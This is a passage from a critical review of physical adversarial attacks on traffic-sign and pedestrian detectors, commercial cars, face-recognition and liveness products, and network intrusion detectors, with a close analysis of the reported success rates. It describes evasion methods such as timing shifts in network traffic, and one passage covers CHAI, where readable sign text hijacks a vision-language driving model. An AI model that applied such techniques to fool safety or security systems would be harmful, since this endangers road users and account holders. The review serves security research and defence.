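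### Patterns designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues thought that the earlier attacks failed because their designers had not considered how a car approaches a sign. They made two changes to the design process and called the result SysAdv.

The first change concerns how large the sign appears in the images used to design the pattern. For a simple camera, the width s of a sign in the image is

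s = L × f / D

where L is the sign's real width, f is the camera's focal length and D is the distance. Earlier attacks had chosen sizes at random, with every size equally likely. But a car moving at a steady speed spends far more time looking at a small, distant sign than at a large, close one. The share of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s².

For example, a sign that is 50 pixels wide at 40 metres is 100 pixels wide at 20 metres and 200 pixels wide at 10 metres. At a constant speed, the car takes twice as long to go from 40 to 20 metres as from 20 to 10. But if all sizes between 50 and 200 pixels are equally likely, two-thirds of the images represent distances from 20 to 10 metres. SysAdv instead chooses sizes in proportion to how often they would appear in the car's camera images.

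The second change restricts the design to distances that affect whether the car stops, from the braking distance to roughly where the detector first finds an ordinary sign. In a separate simulated test, the sticker attack was almost completely ineffective in this range when its designers optimised it for very large signs as well as small ones. It hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, where the car could no longer stop, but in at most 6.1% between 5 and 20 metres.

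The table shows how often the simulated car passed the stop line with the redesigned signs. The original signs had caused no violations in these cases.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 100% | not counted | not counted |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues excluded speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop even for an ordinary sign. The violation rate averaged about 72% over the six remaining cases. More realistic sizes alone raised the rate to only 20% on average, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%, so most of the effect came from combining the two.

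The car was more vulnerable at higher speeds because it had to recognise the sign from farther away, where the pattern worked best. At 35 mph, YOLOv5 missed the redesigned sign in 93% to 100% of frames in the stretch before the car had to brake. At 25 mph, the car could wait until the sign was much closer. YOLOv5 detected it in about 96% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, and the violation rate was zero. The 10% in the table required an extra penalty that made the pattern smoother.

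These results change how the earlier zeros should be interpreted. The tracker and planner had coped with patterns that worked at the wrong distances, but they gave little protection against patterns designed for the right ones. However, the attacker had considerable advantages. They knew the detector's internals, could estimate the car's speed and braking distance, and did not have to fool any other sensor.

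### Pedestrians and second sensors

Wang and colleagues also tested the patterned T-shirt that Xu and colleagues designed to hide its wearer from detectors. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the SysAdv version.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
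| YOLOv3 | 0% → 50% | 50% → 100% | 80% → 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% → 70% | 10% → 80% | 60% → 90% |

The new version caused a collision in 82% of runs on average, and the original pattern in 47%. The claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the car therefore does not hold for pedestrians.

The evidence for the shirt is weaker than for stop signs. The researchers added the shirt's pattern to real videos digitally instead of printing and filming it, so the test leaves out folds, fading and printing errors. They also did not report a comparison with an ordinary shirt, so we cannot tell how many collisions happened because the detector has difficulty detecting distant pedestrians in any clothes.

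Later work on pedestrian detectors does not fill this gap. Printed copies of the transferable patch from April 2026, described earlier, were tested at distances of up to 1.5 metres. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in 0.13 seconds, far too little time to brake.

A pedestrian gains nothing by being invisible to cars, so the more plausible danger is that someone who wears such a garment to avoid surveillance cameras also becomes harder for cars to detect. None of these experiments tested whether a garment designed to hide its wearer from one also hides them from the other.

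Lidar should help against printed patterns, because they do not change the wearer's shape. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar, which they expect to make attacks harder. They do not consider this a complete defence, and cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), on physical attacks against systems that combine the two sensors. An object's shape affects both its appearance in an image and how it reflects laser pulses, so one specially shaped object can mislead both sensors. However, the attacker then has to put a solid object in the road, which is more conspicuous than a sticker and may be dangerous to hit in itself.

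### False obstacles and false instructions

Suppose a car at 30 mph brakes hard for a phantom obstacle, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car travels 20 metres before it begins to slow. If the cars were 15 metres apart when the first one braked, and both brake equally hard, they will collide.

It can be easier to make the tracker accept a false object than to make it drop a real one. Apollo's settings require 4 detections in a row to accept an object and 6 misses in a row to drop it. The research tracker requires 4 and 40. Such settings make sense for ordinary errors, since losing track of a real pedestrian is usually worse than briefly tracking a false one. But they also help an attacker who wants the car to brake.

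The early results for false stop signs were modest. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLOv2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames filmed from within 3 metres. Zhao and colleagues later put a 60 cm poster on a stick beside the road. At 30 km/h, the detector reported a false stop sign in 76% of frames on a straight road and 78% at a crossroads.

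Their posters worked best at short range, unlike the patches that hid real signs. On a cloudy day, the success rate was over 98% at 5 to 10 metres. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car might brake immediately if a stop sign appeared at that distance, but they did not test this. The car could also keep driving if its planner calculated that there was no room to stop. Either response could be dangerous, depending on the traffic behind and ahead.

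Research reported in September 2026 measured how a driving system responded to false distances. The attack used repeating patterns to cause errors in stereo depth estimation, which calculates distance by matching points between the views of two cameras. When a pattern repeats, one point has several plausible matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. An attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a driving framework. The attack did not target an object detector, so protecting the detector would not necessarily prevent it.

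CHAI, another recent attack, used readable text on signs to target a vision-language driving model, which interprets images and words together and chooses what the car should do. The text redirected the model in 81.8% of tests. The model could detect the sign correctly and still go wrong by treating its words as an instruction, so this attack also did not depend on a missing or false box.

Adjusting the tracker reduces one risk but increases the other. If the tracker accepts objects sooner and keeps them longer, the planner is less likely to lose a hidden pedestrian, but the car will brake for more phantom objects. Requiring more detections before accepting an object reduces this false braking but delays the car's response to real people. An independent sensor can reduce both kinds of error, provided that the same attack does not also work on it.

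## Tests on cars and face-recognition products

Carmakers do not publish the detectors, trackers and planners in the cars they sell. Simulations such as SysAdv's therefore have to use public software and cannot show how a particular car would respond to a printed sign. Suppliers of face-recognition products are similarly secretive. Researchers can still buy, rent or borrow these products, attack them and record what happens.

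### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Wang also led the SysAdv study. All four cars are from brands popular in the United States and show the driver the signs their cameras recognise. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, making five car-sign pairs.

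The team reproduced three published attacks: the stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Zhao and colleagues' patches, and FTE. Each had already transferred to other detectors in physical tests. The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Without an attack, the cars displayed the sign every time.

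| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published success rate but worked on none of the cars, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed production model. The car that missed the stop signs also recognises speed limits, and it displayed all of them.

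The original papers mostly counted missed frames, while the car test counted whole approaches, so the car test's average is likely to be lower even if the cars' detectors are no better than public ones.

The low test speed also favoured the cars by giving them more time to find the sign. The roof had a 5 mph limit, and at that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. The attacks might therefore work more often at normal speeds. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they do not cover rain, dusk or night.

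The attacks probably didn't fail because they were poorly reproduced. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own versions and checked them on public detectors under the original conditions. The stickers and FTE came within about three percentage points of the published results, and the version of Zhao and colleagues' patches did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%).

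Three runs each are too few to rule out that some of the 28 failed combinations work occasionally. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argue that many more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes the total sales of five brands (Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai). They list one candidate model from each brand but tested only four of the five, without revealing which. Four of the brands would account for between about 19% and 30%, depending on which one they left out. Even that range is correct only if every model from a brand has the same system as the one tested.

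### A sign seen for one second

Wang and colleagues also found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and kept it until they had passed its position. The trackers in public driving software typically drop an object within three seconds.

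This memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single detection during the approach is enough for the car to store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability f_i. If the moments are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

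appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

With a success chance of 0.5 at each of ten moments, an attack hides an object at all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and makes one appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment would succeed at all ten about 35% of the time.

Successive moments in a real approach are correlated, because the pattern, the camera and the weather stay the same and the distance and angle change gradually. A detector that misses the sign at 20 metres will probably miss it at 19 metres too. In the extreme case, where the result at the first moment determines all the others, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time. The true figures for ten such moments would normally lie between 50% and the figures for independent moments, so memory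 favours appearing attacks, but usually by less than the formulas imply.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They calculated the number of moments from the car's speed and the time it needs to store a sign, and averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The table compares the average rate at which detectors missed the sign with the attack's estimated success rate against a car that stores signs.

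| Attack | Target detector: missed | Target detector: with memory | Six other detectors: missed | Six other detectors: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at a single range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and in 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car that stores detected signs would almost certainly store this one at 15 to 20 metres.

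The estimates for hiding attacks are less reassuring for a car that has to brake, because they count an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. The stickers worked worst at 5 to 10 metres, where the detector found the sign in 90% of frames. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even with the hardest braking, so it could recognise and display the sign at that range and still cross the line.

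Memory also cannot fully explain why so few attacks worked on the cars. The one car without a memory for signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that missed the stop signs was one of the three with a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a possible major factor. They suggest that the vulnerable car may use an older model, or settings that reduce false alarms, but they could not check this.

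### False signs and projected phantoms

Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, but their calculations suggest that such attacks would do much better than hiding attacks. For Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack, they estimate success rates of 87.6% against the target detector and 64.2% against other detectors, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack from the same study. Measured frame by frame, the hiding attack had looked about three times as effective as the appearing attack against the target detector.

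*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an appearing attack on two production cars. The method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design pictures that look like street art or advertising to people but that detectors classify as traffic signs. The team drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either ahead of the car or to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

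This result would be expected if the cars remember signs, but memory may not be the cause. DiffSign also does far better on public detectors than older attacks of the appearing type. Its average success rate across eight detectors is 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for Zhao and colleagues' attack. The two car studies used different attacks and signs, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% does not measure the effect of memory.

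A car that shows a sign on its display does not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs and Zhao and colleagues' attack never did. The detector did not recognise Zhao and colleagues' pattern until the car was about 15 metres away, too late to affect the car's decision. The estimates of 64.2% and 87.6% for that attack count detections at any distance, so they are a poor guide to whether a car would brake.

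Human drivers are harder to fool. Of 121 people who looked at the pictures, 21% took DiffSign's fake stop sign for a real one, while 90% judged a genuine stop sign to be real. A driver who checks the road would probably ignore a false 5 km/h limit on the display, but a car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it detects might slow down before the driver could intervene.

An attacker may not need a computed pattern to create a false object. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues described "split-second phantom attacks" on driver-assistance systems. A phantom is a projected image, which a single camera may record much as it would a real object. Wang and colleagues class this work with attacks on sensors rather than attacks on detection models. Training a detector to resist adversarial patterns may not help against phantoms, because an accurate picture of a stop sign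 contains no such pattern.

Sign memory could prolong a phantom's effect, because a car that has stored a false sign may keep it after the projection ends. But the shortest display in the memory test lasted one second, so the test does not show whether a car would store a sign that appears for only a fraction of a second.

### A phone screen in front of a face camera

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a dodging attack on a commercial face-recognition camera. Their method, DiPA, displays the adversarial pattern on a smartphone that the user holds near their mouth. The team computed the patterns on three public recognition models, without access to the camera's own model. Each of the five volunteers had five patterns per method, and the team tried each pattern five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

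The table compares two versions of DiPA with three earlier methods: Sibling-Attack, FaceOff and AdvMask. One version includes the smoothness penalty often used in attacks meant for printing, and the other does not. The team also used the online service Face++ and the public model MobileFaceNet to measure the similarity between a face with the pattern and the same face without it, where lower similarity means a stronger attack.

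| Method | Success against the camera | Similarity, Face++ | Similarity, MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 0.24 | 0.804 | 0.20 |
| FaceOff | 0.24 | 0.787 | 0.26 |
| AdvMask | 0.28 | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| DiPA with the penalty | 0.56 | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| DiPA without the penalty | 0.48 | 0.777 | 0.17 |

Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a pattern on a screen needs the penalty less, and that removing it gives the design more freedom. Their success rates do not support this. The version with the penalty succeeded more often against the camera (0.56 versus 0.48) and did better on both similarity measures. The version without it did better only on the camera's average confidence that a face was present (62.6 versus 61.6). The difference in success rate was ten trials from five people, so it does not show that the penalty helps either.

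Both versions succeeded more often than the earlier methods. A weakness of the comparison is that the team displayed every pattern on a phone, although Sibling-Attack was originally a digital attack. They report that the camera still detected the person correctly when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, which suggests that covering the mouth was not enough by itself. They give no success rates for these controls.

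DiPA disrupts face recognition but leaves face detection working. Like other dodging attacks, it does not get anyone past a login, and an authorised user whom the camera fails to recognise can lower the phone and try again.

### Deepfakes and commercial liveness services

Attacks that admit an impostor to a commercial service have mostly used methods other than adversarial examples. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested services from six leading Chinese vendors with deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of real people. They assumed that the attacker had only one photograph of the victim. A deepfake imitates a face and does not have to target the weaknesses of a particular model, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

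The services offered four kinds of check. Some accepted a still image or a silent video, while others required the user to speak a series of digits or make certain movements. An attack succeeded only if the image or video passed every check, including the comparison with the victim's face.

The most effective deepfake method passed two vendors' still-image checks more than 95% of the time. For silent video, the best method passed at least 40% of the time with each of the five vendors that offered this check, and more than 90% of the time with one of them. Asking the user to make movements added little protection, and up to 80% of the deepfakes still passed one vendor's check.

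Li and colleagues also found that one vendor's service accepted a video in which the lips did not move, although the vendor claimed that its spoken-digit check compared the user's lips with the sound. Another vendor's service did compare them and rejected every deepfake with mismatched lips, but it remained vulnerable to deepfakes whose lip movements matched the sound.

Some services accepted deepfakes more often than genuine images. One passed 78% of the deepfakes from the best method and 68% of the genuine images, and another passed 56% and 42% respectively. Rejecting many genuine images therefore did not ensure that a service would block deepfakes. The genuine images came from social media, so these figures do not measure how often the services reject real customers.

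Services from vendors outside China had the same weakness. The attacks' highest success rates were 84% against a German vendor's basic check, 82% against its check with movements, 90% against a French vendor and 52% against a South Korean one. Li and colleagues then tested four apps that used such services, run by an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. They replaced the camera's video with deepfakes of volunteers who had agreed to let their accounts be used. All four apps accepted the deepfakes.

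Unlike DiPA, these attacks let an impostor in. They require control of the video, which someone logging in remotely often has. The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced a project to detect deepfakes.

### Liveness tests since 2022

*Living a Lie* (2024) examined 18 software libraries that mobile apps use for face recognition. Firc, Drtil and colleagues write in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) that this study showed an attacker can defeat a deployed liveness check by replacing the camera's video, even when the vendor advertises an active test, which asks the user to do something.

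Firc and colleagues tested live face swaps, which change an attacker's face into the victim's as the attacker moves, against their own prototype. Their results therefore do not show how well products on sale would perform. In 108 sessions with six volunteers, the prototype accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. The team left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many, so the rates for all attempts could be different.

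Instructions that exposed older face swaps may not expose newer ones. Firc and colleagues tested two face-swap tools and found that swaps made with one of them were harder to detect when users were asked to cover part of their face than when they were asked to hold still. This tool can leave a hand in front of the face unaltered. The finding is tentative because the test involved only six people, but it is a reason to repeat product tests as attacks change.

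The US Department of Homeland Security has commissioned larger tests of commercial liveness products. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems in an earlier round stopped every attack. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems in a later round had an error rate of 0%. Performance again varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

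A low error rate on screens and printouts does not show that a product can resist the injected-video attacks in Li and colleagues' study. A screen or printout is shown to the camera, whereas injected video replaces what the camera records. Firc and colleagues point out that the international standard for testing attacks shown to the camera does not cover injected video.

Many phones can be fooled by a much simpler attack, a printed photograph of the owner. Which?'s *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that this unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that the consumer organisation had tested since October 2022. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that, in tests by a consumers' association, a photograph fooled 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%), compared with 43% of those tested three years earlier. The two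 reports may cover many of the same phones.

Each phone model counts once in these percentages, however many people use it. Unlocking a phone does not necessarily give a thief access to the owner's bank account, which may require another check. But a thief who can unlock a phone with a photograph does not need to compute an adversarial pattern.

### Results without names

A product test can show whether an attack works on one version of a complete system, including parts outsiders do not know about. The two attacks that hid stop signs show that a pattern computed on a public detector can work on a production car. The 28 failures do not show that the other systems are safe, because a better pattern, another speed or different light might change the result. A software update could also make any of these results out of date.

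Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results and agreed not to identify the cars. Owners of the five candidate models therefore cannot find out whether theirs is the one that missed stop signs, and other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model or check whether the manufacturer has fixed the fault. Ma and colleagues also withheld the makes of their cars. The two studies share two authors, but readers cannot tell whether the teams tested any of the same models.

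Li and colleagues replaced vendors' names with codes, so a bank cannot look up whether its supplier was included. Homeland Security also uses codes for the products it tests, though companies can identify themselves. The supplier of the system with the 0% error rate did, but a company with a poor result has little reason to.

The consumer tests name phones, and the attack they use is already common knowledge. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* reports that a photograph fooled all of Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, while the newer S26 series passed. Buyers can use these results to choose a phone, and another laboratory can check them. There is a case for withholding product names while a fault remains unfixed, since attackers could use them to choose targets.

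## Experiments on network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detection systems monitor traffic, not camera images, so an intruder has to change what their computer sends to evade one. Researchers have published many experiments on this kind of evasion, but most altered a table of numbers and sent no traffic.

### From packets to an alarm

Computers exchange data in packets. A network intrusion detector copies the packets that pass a point in the network and groups them into flows, usually by their two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. A flow is roughly one conversation between two programs.

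Software then summarises each flow as a row of numbers, called features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used 30 features, including flow duration, number of packets in each direction, mean packet length, bytes per second and the gaps between packets.

A classifier takes the row as input and decides whether to raise an alarm. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of attacks, while others learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when a flow differs too much from it. Random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, are a common choice. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the mean packet size is above 500 bytes.

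Adversarial inputs can fool traffic classifiers as well as image detectors. Any combination of pixel values makes a valid image, even if it shows only noise, but many combinations of flow features describe traffic that cannot exist. Adversarial traffic must also follow network protocols, or the receiving computer will discard it, and it must still carry out the attack.

Some intrusion detection systems turn traffic into images. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) mentions one that arranges flow data in an image-like form and passes it to a convolutional network, a type of model often used for photographs. That system is an image classifier, so it labels the whole input and predicts no boxes. An object detector would have to take an image of a longer stretch of traffic and mark where the attack is. None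 of the experiments described below used an object detector.

### Changing a number and changing the traffic

A feature-space attack changes the features after the software has calculated them, while a traffic-space attack changes the packets from which the software calculates them. The difference is much like that between altering a stored image and printing a pattern for a camera to capture.

Suppose a flow has ten packets and 6,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes, and the detector would not flag it if the mean were 450. A feature-space attack can change the mean to 450 and leave the packet count and total bytes unchanged. But ten packets with a mean of 450 bytes contain 4,500 bytes, not 6,000, so no real flow could have these feature values.

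A real intruder could add small packets instead. With k extra packets of 100 bytes each,

mean = (6,000 + 100k) / (10 + k)

The mean packet size is 457 bytes after four extra packets and 433 after five, so the intruder has now got below 450. But the flow now has 15 packets and 6,500 bytes. If another tree in the forest flags flows with more than 12 packets, it will flag this one because of the same added packets that got the intruder past the first tree.

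Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) described such limits in general terms for what they call problem-space attacks, which change a real object. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, summarise their four kinds of constraint, which apply to traffic roughly as follows:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. An intruder can pad, split, delay or add to their own packets, but usually cannot alter the server's replies.
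- **Preserved semantics.** The altered traffic must still do what the attacker wants, such as guessing passwords or overloading a server.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever the system does before classification, such as discarding malformed packets.
- **Plausibility.** The result must not look obviously artificial to a person or a simple check.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for the unintended changes, such as the extra packets and bytes in the example.

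Zhang and colleagues try to keep features arithmetically consistent with each other. They let the attack change five of the 76 features in their data: the packet counts and total bytes in each direction, and the flow's duration. After each change they recalculate eight others, including the mean packet size, and leave the remaining 63 alone. This is better than changing features independently, but it is still incomplete because the method does not update features that describe the gaps between packets. For example, adding five packets to a flow of ten packets over nine seconds, without changing its duration, should reduce the average gap from one second to 0.64 seconds.

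A feature-space attack also requires the attacker to read or write the features that a system extracts. According to Ennaji and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues modelled what an attacker would need to attack a deployed system and found that attackers rarely have this access in practice.

### Large falls in accuracy from altered features

Raj and colleagues tested three classifiers on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million flows from networks of smart devices. Each flow is labeled as harmless or as one of 11 types of attack. They computed small changes to the features using a neural network's gradient, as in the attacks on stored images, and gave the same altered flows to a random forest. The smallest changes they tested reduced the forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%, while the neural network's accuracy was still 95.5%.

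They conclude that high accuracy on ordinary data can be misleading, and recommend convolutional networks for hostile environments. But the network they tested has six fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so the result is weak evidence about convolutional networks. They attribute the forest's collapse to the sharp thresholds in its trees, which mean a slight change can send a flow down a different branch.

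Accuracy over 12 labels drops even when the classifier mistakes a port scan for a vulnerability scan, which would still raise an alarm, so the fall of 73 percentage points does not mean that 73% of attacks would have escaped detection. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered rows may not correspond to any possible flow, but they consider the changes small enough that an attacker could plausibly make them.

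Some of the changes are too small to make. Raj and colleagues describe the smallest setting as 1% of a feature's range, but they had scaled each feature by its standard deviation, so the setting is actually 1% of a standard deviation. If the packet count has a standard deviation of 40, the attack adds or removes 0.4 of a packet. Their published formula also shifts every feature, including the number that encodes the protocol.

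Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tried to find out which features matter to the detector without seeing its classifier or alarms. Their attacker records traffic, makes slight random changes to it and sends it back into the network. The attacker then watches the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. A sudden shift in one of these may mean that the detector is sensitive to a recent change. Statistical tests then link the shifts to particular features.

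The method picked out four features: duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. Ennaji and colleagues altered these in data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used collection of simulated traffic, and tested a random forest on the result:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.25% | 48% |
| Recall (share of attacks detected) | 97% | 44% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were real attacks) | 97% | 48% |

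They call this a strict black-box attack, but an outsider cannot normally see the processor load or memory use of a security device. Someone who can see them probably already has access to the machine or its management system.

The printed algorithm also shifts each feature separately, without recalculating the others. Take a flow of 100 packets over 10 seconds, or 10 packets per second. If we invent possible standard deviations, the attack might change these values to 130 packets, 16 seconds and 25 packets per second, even though 130 packets over 16 seconds is about 8 per second. Ennaji and colleagues report that an anomaly detector missed 84% of the altered flows, and conclude that the attack is very hard to detect. But dividing packets by duration could expose rows like the one in this example.

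The fall in precision raises a further doubt because it suggests that the researchers altered harmless flows too. An intruder can alter only their own traffic, so the number of false alarms about other people's traffic should stay the same. If recall had fallen from 97% to 44% and nothing else had changed, precision would still have been about 94%. The reported 48% implies about 16 times as many false alarms per attack. The researchers' algorithm does apply the change to every flow it receives.

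The test data may also have changed. Under the paper's definitions of the three measures, about one flow in eight was an attack in the first test and about half were in the second. The 44% recall is therefore the most relevant figure for an intruder, though it comes from altered features rather than altered traffic.

### Attacks that change packets

Han and colleagues (2021) altered the traffic itself. According to Ennaji and colleagues in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, the method changes the gaps between malicious packets and adds packets whose size and protocol layer are tuned to evade the detector. It combines a generative model with particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The attacker has to know how the detector calculates its features, but not which classifier it uses. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker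 has access to the features themselves, particularly if the detector uses a public tool to calculate them.

Other traffic-space attacks have had high reported success rates. The same review covers an attack by Tan and colleagues that changes packets as the intruder sends them. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time. The review also covers TANTRA, which changes only the timing of packets. TANTRA learns the usual delays between harmless packets on the target network and gives malicious packets similar delays. Its average evasion rate was 99.99% across eight types of attack and three anomaly detectors.

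TANTRA shows that an attack can obey the constraints of network traffic and still be effective. However, the attacker needs a recording of normal traffic from the target network, and the new timing may slow the attack considerably. For example, a packet flood sent at an ordinary rate may no longer overload its target.

In their own experiment, Ennaji and colleagues tried to evade industrial detectors through timing alone, without a recording of normal traffic or any contact with the detector. Their method, the Phantom State Attack, exploits the fact that many detectors divide time into windows, here two seconds long, and calculate separate features for each.

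Suppose a flow has five packets between seconds 2 and 4, the last two at 3.90 and 3.95 seconds. If the intruder delays both by slightly more than a tenth of a second, they fall into the next window. The detector then counts three packets where there would have been five. For a packet sent at time t and a window of length T, the shortest distance to a boundary is

d = min(t mod T, T − t mod T)

The attack moves the packet only if d is within a budget. The budget is the smaller of a fixed limit, from 0.10 to 1.00 seconds, and the standard deviation of the gaps between the flow's packets. If packets fall evenly within two-second windows, one in ten is within 0.10 seconds of a boundary. In the experiment, the attack moved 8.7% of packets on average with the smallest limit and 78.4% with the largest.

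Ennaji and colleagues applied the attack to recordings from two industrial test networks, ToN-IoT and DataSense. They shifted the packets' timestamps, regrouped the packets into windows and recalculated every feature. The table shows selected results at the largest budget. Each result is the share of previously detected attack windows that the classifier no longer flagged.

| Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
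|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, denial of service from many machines | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| DataSense, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense, denial of service from many machines | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The two denial-of-service rows differ so much partly because the DataSense traffic is slow. It ties up a server by holding connections open and sends few packets, so a small shift can change a window completely or leave it empty. An empty window produces no record to classify, and Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that part of the success on slow traffic comes from such windows. They describe a second success rate that excludes empty windows, but their results table contains only one set of rates.

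Emptying a window moves its packets to a neighbouring window, where the detector may flag them. A single alarm may be enough for an operator to investigate. If each window had an independent 41% chance of escaping detection, an attack lasting ten windows (20 seconds) would avoid every alarm about once in 7,500 attempts. At 96%, it would do so about two times in three. Neighbouring windows from the same attack are probably not independent, so the true figures could differ widely, but the average evasion rate per window is a poor guide to whether the intruder goes unnoticed.

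The attack also becomes easier to notice as it becomes more effective. About 84% of the backdoor traffic passed four timing checks at the smallest budget, and 34% passed at the largest. The whole experiment used stored recordings, so it does not show whether the delayed attacks would still have worked on live equipment.

### Success rates for impossible traffic

For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues also attacked the features directly. One method repeatedly changed a window's features and checked how the random forest classified it. On the backdoor traffic, this method succeeded substantially more often than the timing attack. Across seven types of attack, the total number of queries ranged from 10 to 328,870 per type and exceeded 2,000 for all but one. A real intruder would have to send many of those queries as suspicious traffic, which the operator could log.

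They then checked whether the altered windows were arithmetically consistent, for instance whether the packet count, duration and gaps between packets matched. Roughly 44% to 67% of windows failed in the feature-space attacks. In the timing attack, 3% to 15% of the backdoor windows and 8% to 48% of the ransomware windows failed, depending on the budget.

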